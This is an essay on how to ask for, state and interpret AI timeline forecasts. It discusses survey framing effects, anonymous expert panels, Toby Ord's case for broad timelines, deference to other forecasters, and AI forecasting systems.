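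A smaller change to the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the chance that AI would be able to do all tasks within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away for those given fixed periods and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities. Asking about the next 50 years may make distant dates seem normal, while asking for the 90% date may push people to name a year by which AI is almost certain to be able to do all tasks. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never get there can't answer the 90% question correctly unless "never" is an allowed answer.

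This effect doesn't always appear. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey that used both kinds of question to ask when AI will have conscious experiences and found no significant difference. But some effects are far larger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

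An individual can answer both ways and reconcile the results, which the surveys didn't do. A researcher who names 2040 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely should also say how likely it is by 2036. If they say 15%, the two forecasts imply a 35% chance that AGI arrives in the four years between, and most people would want to change one of the numbers.

The forecasts in the table are now out of date. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By July 2026, when the podcaster Wiblin discussed it with Toby Ord, AI had already disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

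### What anonymous panels gain and lose

A panel that publishes its members' answers without names can spare them the ridicule and career risks that distort public forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Repeating questions shows how opinion changes, and asking many people shows how much they disagree, which they may not realize. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% of those asked thought they differed "not much" from the typical researcher about when AI would be able to do all tasks, even though individual forecasts varied enormously.

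But readers can't use an anonymous forecast to decide whom to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues in which a quarter of experts gave AI a chance of about 81% or more of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If AI does solve one by then, the result will favour the first group's forecasts over the second's by at least 2.7 to one. If the experts had published under their own names, readers would then also know whose other forecasts deserve more weight and whom to ask about their reasoning. A panel could keep much of this benefit by giving each member a permanent pseudonym and publishing an accuracy record under it.

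Anonymity also doesn't correct for who takes part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They expected AI to match humans at all tasks earlier than others did, so their lower response rate probably made the survey's dates slightly too late.

Panel organisers can also misreport a result. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would and otherwise no one would. Yet the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. The institute corrected the report after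 criticism from two forum users, including titotal, who explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The other critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have led respondents to expect more. Respondents who expected less progress than that still had to choose it as the best match. A researcher asked in conversation can object to the choices, but a survey respondent usually can't.

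### Choosing the event

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He chose this event because it marks the deadline for making AI safe. A reader of his 2026 essay on timelines objected that the forecast would be hard to grade, because people could argue for years about whether an AI was able to take over the world.

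Ord answered that a precisely defined event can differ from the one that matters. For example, the date when AI will be able to replace 99% of remote jobs may depend on the last few jobs, which people might keep for legal reasons or because customers want to deal with a person. A planner would then also have to forecast how that date relates to the one that matters.

Both are right, because forecasts have different uses. Someone who wants credit for being right needs to forecast an event that a stranger can check, but someone planning a career can use a vaguer event as long as everyone in the conversation understands it. A researcher advising a government should preferably forecast both kinds of event and guess the time between them.

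A forecast should also state the date it was made. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an older finding, from limited data, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. A person who says "20 years" in 2006 and again in 2026 has moved the date from 2026 to 2046 without saying so. If they instead write "As of December 2026, my median is 2046", readers can easily see whether their next forecast has changed.

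### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, as he told Wiblin in July 2026, but his 80% range runs from about three to about 100 years away.

He argues that a narrow range makes sense only if a person is confident that many equally well-informed people are wrong. This is a good argument for anyone who can't tell which expert has made a mistake, but it is weaker for someone who has found a mistake, as Hobbhahn did in the biological anchors report's figure for algorithmic progress.

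Ord also points out that even experts known for predicting early or late dates give broad forecasts. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast, made earlier in 2026, of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. It gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five.

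The breadth of a forecast affects which projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time. Even if transformative AI would make the book worthless, writing it still has about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

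One reader, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, agreed with much of this but still thought most people should prepare for early arrival. The reader argued that AI is more dangerous if it comes early, that early arrival is easier to plan for because little will have changed, and that preparing for it usually remains useful if AI comes late. Ord accepts some of these advantages but wants people to specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s. A broad forecast alone can't settle this disagreement, because they also differ about how much good people can do in each case.

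Ord's figures also predate METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Someone with a broad distribution should still update it when evidence like this appears, and can shift a lot of probability into the next few years while keeping the long tail.

A full probability distribution is hard to explain in casual conversation. When a reader asked for something simpler, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is clear and short, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 20%. Giving the dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75% adds only a few words. Another reader noted that American universities similarly report the range of the middle half of their students' test scores, but the first reader doubted that most of their friends would follow even three numbers.

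### Whose forecast is it?

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample answers for people who haven't studied the question. They could say that they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it the most, or that they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to. Someone who used Cotra's model with their own numbers could add that they spent 30 minutes on it. Each answer takes a few seconds and lets the listener judge how much new evidence it contains.

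One commenter there described what happens otherwise. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain capability. They said that smart people they trusted believed it, and some of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the people who spoke to the commenter were largely repeating one opinion.

Separating an independent view from a final one is harder than it sounds. Another commenter warned that people often think technical arguments have persuaded them when they are trusting the person making the arguments. Writing down a number before reading other forecasts helps, but only the first time. After that, people can at least follow the advice in *Tools for deferring gracefully* and say that they *might* be deferring.

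Which view to give depends on the listener. A colleague who is combining several forecasts should ask for the independent view, even though it may be less accurate, because it contains information the others may lack. The final view is usually more useful to a student who will hear only one forecast.

The phrase "your timelines" can also lead to bad advice. *You should say "timelines" instead of "your timelines"* gives the example of Bob, who has a ten-year timeline and asks Alice whether he should do a certain project. Alice thinks the project makes sense only if AGI is more than six years away. She goes by Bob's timeline and says yes, even though her own timeline is four years and she thinks he shouldn't do it. On this view, people should debate timelines as claims about the world rather than respect them as personal property.

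Several readers defended conditional advice. One compared it to telling a friend not to retire to Santa Fe because living at high altitude is unhealthy. Stating the reason lets the friend disagree with it. Another thought an experienced adviser shouldn't make people settle a background dispute before helping them with an urgent decision.

Alice can satisfy both sides by saying, "It makes sense if AGI is more than six years away, but I doubt that it is." She should also check her advice against her whole distribution. Suppose the project is worth ten units if AGI takes more than six years and nothing otherwise, while Bob's alternative is worth three units either way. The project is better if the chance that AGI takes that long is above 30%. Someone with a four-year median could easily put that chance at 35%, so Alice may have been right to say yes. The phrase "your timelines" is reasonable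 for finding out what someone believes, but it is a poor basis for advice if it stops the adviser from disagreeing.

### Does everyone need a view of their own?

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes why its writer once saw no reason to form an opinion. Kokotajlo and Cotra had spent thousands more hours on the question, so a newcomer seemed unlikely to do better. The writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's timeline.

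Deferring to one person at random can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose six equally credible forecasters give AGI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 65% chance of arriving within five years, and a student should start a five-year course if the chance is below 40%. The average is 30%, so the student should start. But if the student rolled a die to choose which forecaster to follow, there would be a one in three chance of deciding not to start.

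The writer came to think that "there exists no neutral deferring", because choosing an expert already requires a judgement. Choosing between superforecasters and company leaders, for example, means weighing track records against inside information. The writer therefore recommends "mindful" deference, in which people learn enough about the arguments to choose experts sensibly and to notice when new evidence should change the forecast. They consider this better than blind deference but not as good as developing good judgement about the technical questions.

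This is good advice for people whose work depends on timelines, but it doesn't follow that everyone in the field needs a number. Someone who secures AI companies' computers may do the same work whether AGI is five or 15 years away. *Enough about AI timelines* suggests that some people who changed their plans too readily would have been better off knowing roughly 90% less about the debate. Another forum writer thinks changing a median forecast from six years to 15 usually changes little, but raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% should change a lot. Most people could therefore manage with a rough estimate of the one probability that affects their plans.

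A field also has a problem if everyone in it adopts the same forecast, even a correct one. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* points out that if every funder uses that forecast to choose the few best projects, they may all support work that produces results within ten years, leaving work that takes 30 unfunded. People can avoid this while agreeing on the forecast if they divide up the work, as Ord recommends.

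The same essay is a good example of a full answer given reluctantly. Its author disliked giving probabilities because they encourage copying and combine things the author understood with things they didn't, such as how many people would be doing original AI research in 15 years. The author still defined AGI and gave it a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the following 45 or so, with a median of about 2075 and a long tail. Those dates now look very late, so a well-expressed forecast can still be poor, but readers can see which assumptions to question.

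### One exchange, done badly and well

A student at a conference asks a researcher, "What are your timelines?" The researcher doesn't know why the student is asking, but answers, "2030." The student doesn't know what the researcher expects to happen in 2030, how likely the researcher thinks it is, or whether the researcher worked out the date.

The student could instead ask, "When do you think AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs? I'm deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate in January, so it would help to have rough dates by which you think this is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. Take your time, and it's fine if you'd rather not say."

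The researcher might answer, "As of December 2026, I'd say 25% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045. My own reasoning gives a median of 2036, but I've moved it earlier because I trust Lifland and Kokotajlo. I'm assuming nobody deliberately slows development down. If AI research is still speeding up next summer, I'll move all the dates earlier, and if the recent jump fades, I'll move them later. On my current forecast, you have about a 60% chance of finishing your doctorate first."

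The last sentence matters most to the student. It comes from spreading the probability evenly between 2029 and 2033, which puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 at 37.5%. The student would still learn most of what they need from a range of 50% to 70%. A researcher in a hurry could give only the event, the three dates and the source of the forecast.

Letting people pass is important because they will give numbers whether or not they have thought about them. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, but on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. However, letting people pass can skew the results, since those who still answer may be unusually enthusiastic or worried. A survey can deal with this by asking everyone for a best guess and how much thought they have given it, then reporting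 the answers separately by level of thought.

### What AI forecasters leave for researchers

Anyone can now get a good short-range forecast without asking a researcher. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

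This doesn't show that AI systems can forecast AGI decades ahead, because neither they nor people have a track record on that. The systems' AGI forecasts probably also draw on what Kokotajlo, Cotra and others have published, so treating them as new opinions could count the same people twice. If thousands of researchers consult the same two or three systems, the researchers' forecasts will have the same errors.

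Researchers can still supply evidence that no forecasting system has had access to, such as unpublished results or a colleague's failed experiment. They can also decide which events matter and how likely an event must be before they act. Because a number alone is now easy to get elsewhere, an interviewer who wants to learn something from an applicant should ask what published forecasts have missed.

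People and AI systems can also divide up the work. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance by 2031 if AI research is still accelerating next summer, and 30% if it isn't. An AI forecaster puts the chance of continued acceleration at 40%. The researcher's forecast today should then be

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%

A researcher who had been saying 50% would have to lower that figure, dispute the system's 40%, or admit that one of the conditional forecasts was wrong. By the end of the summer, they would also know which of the two forecasts to use.
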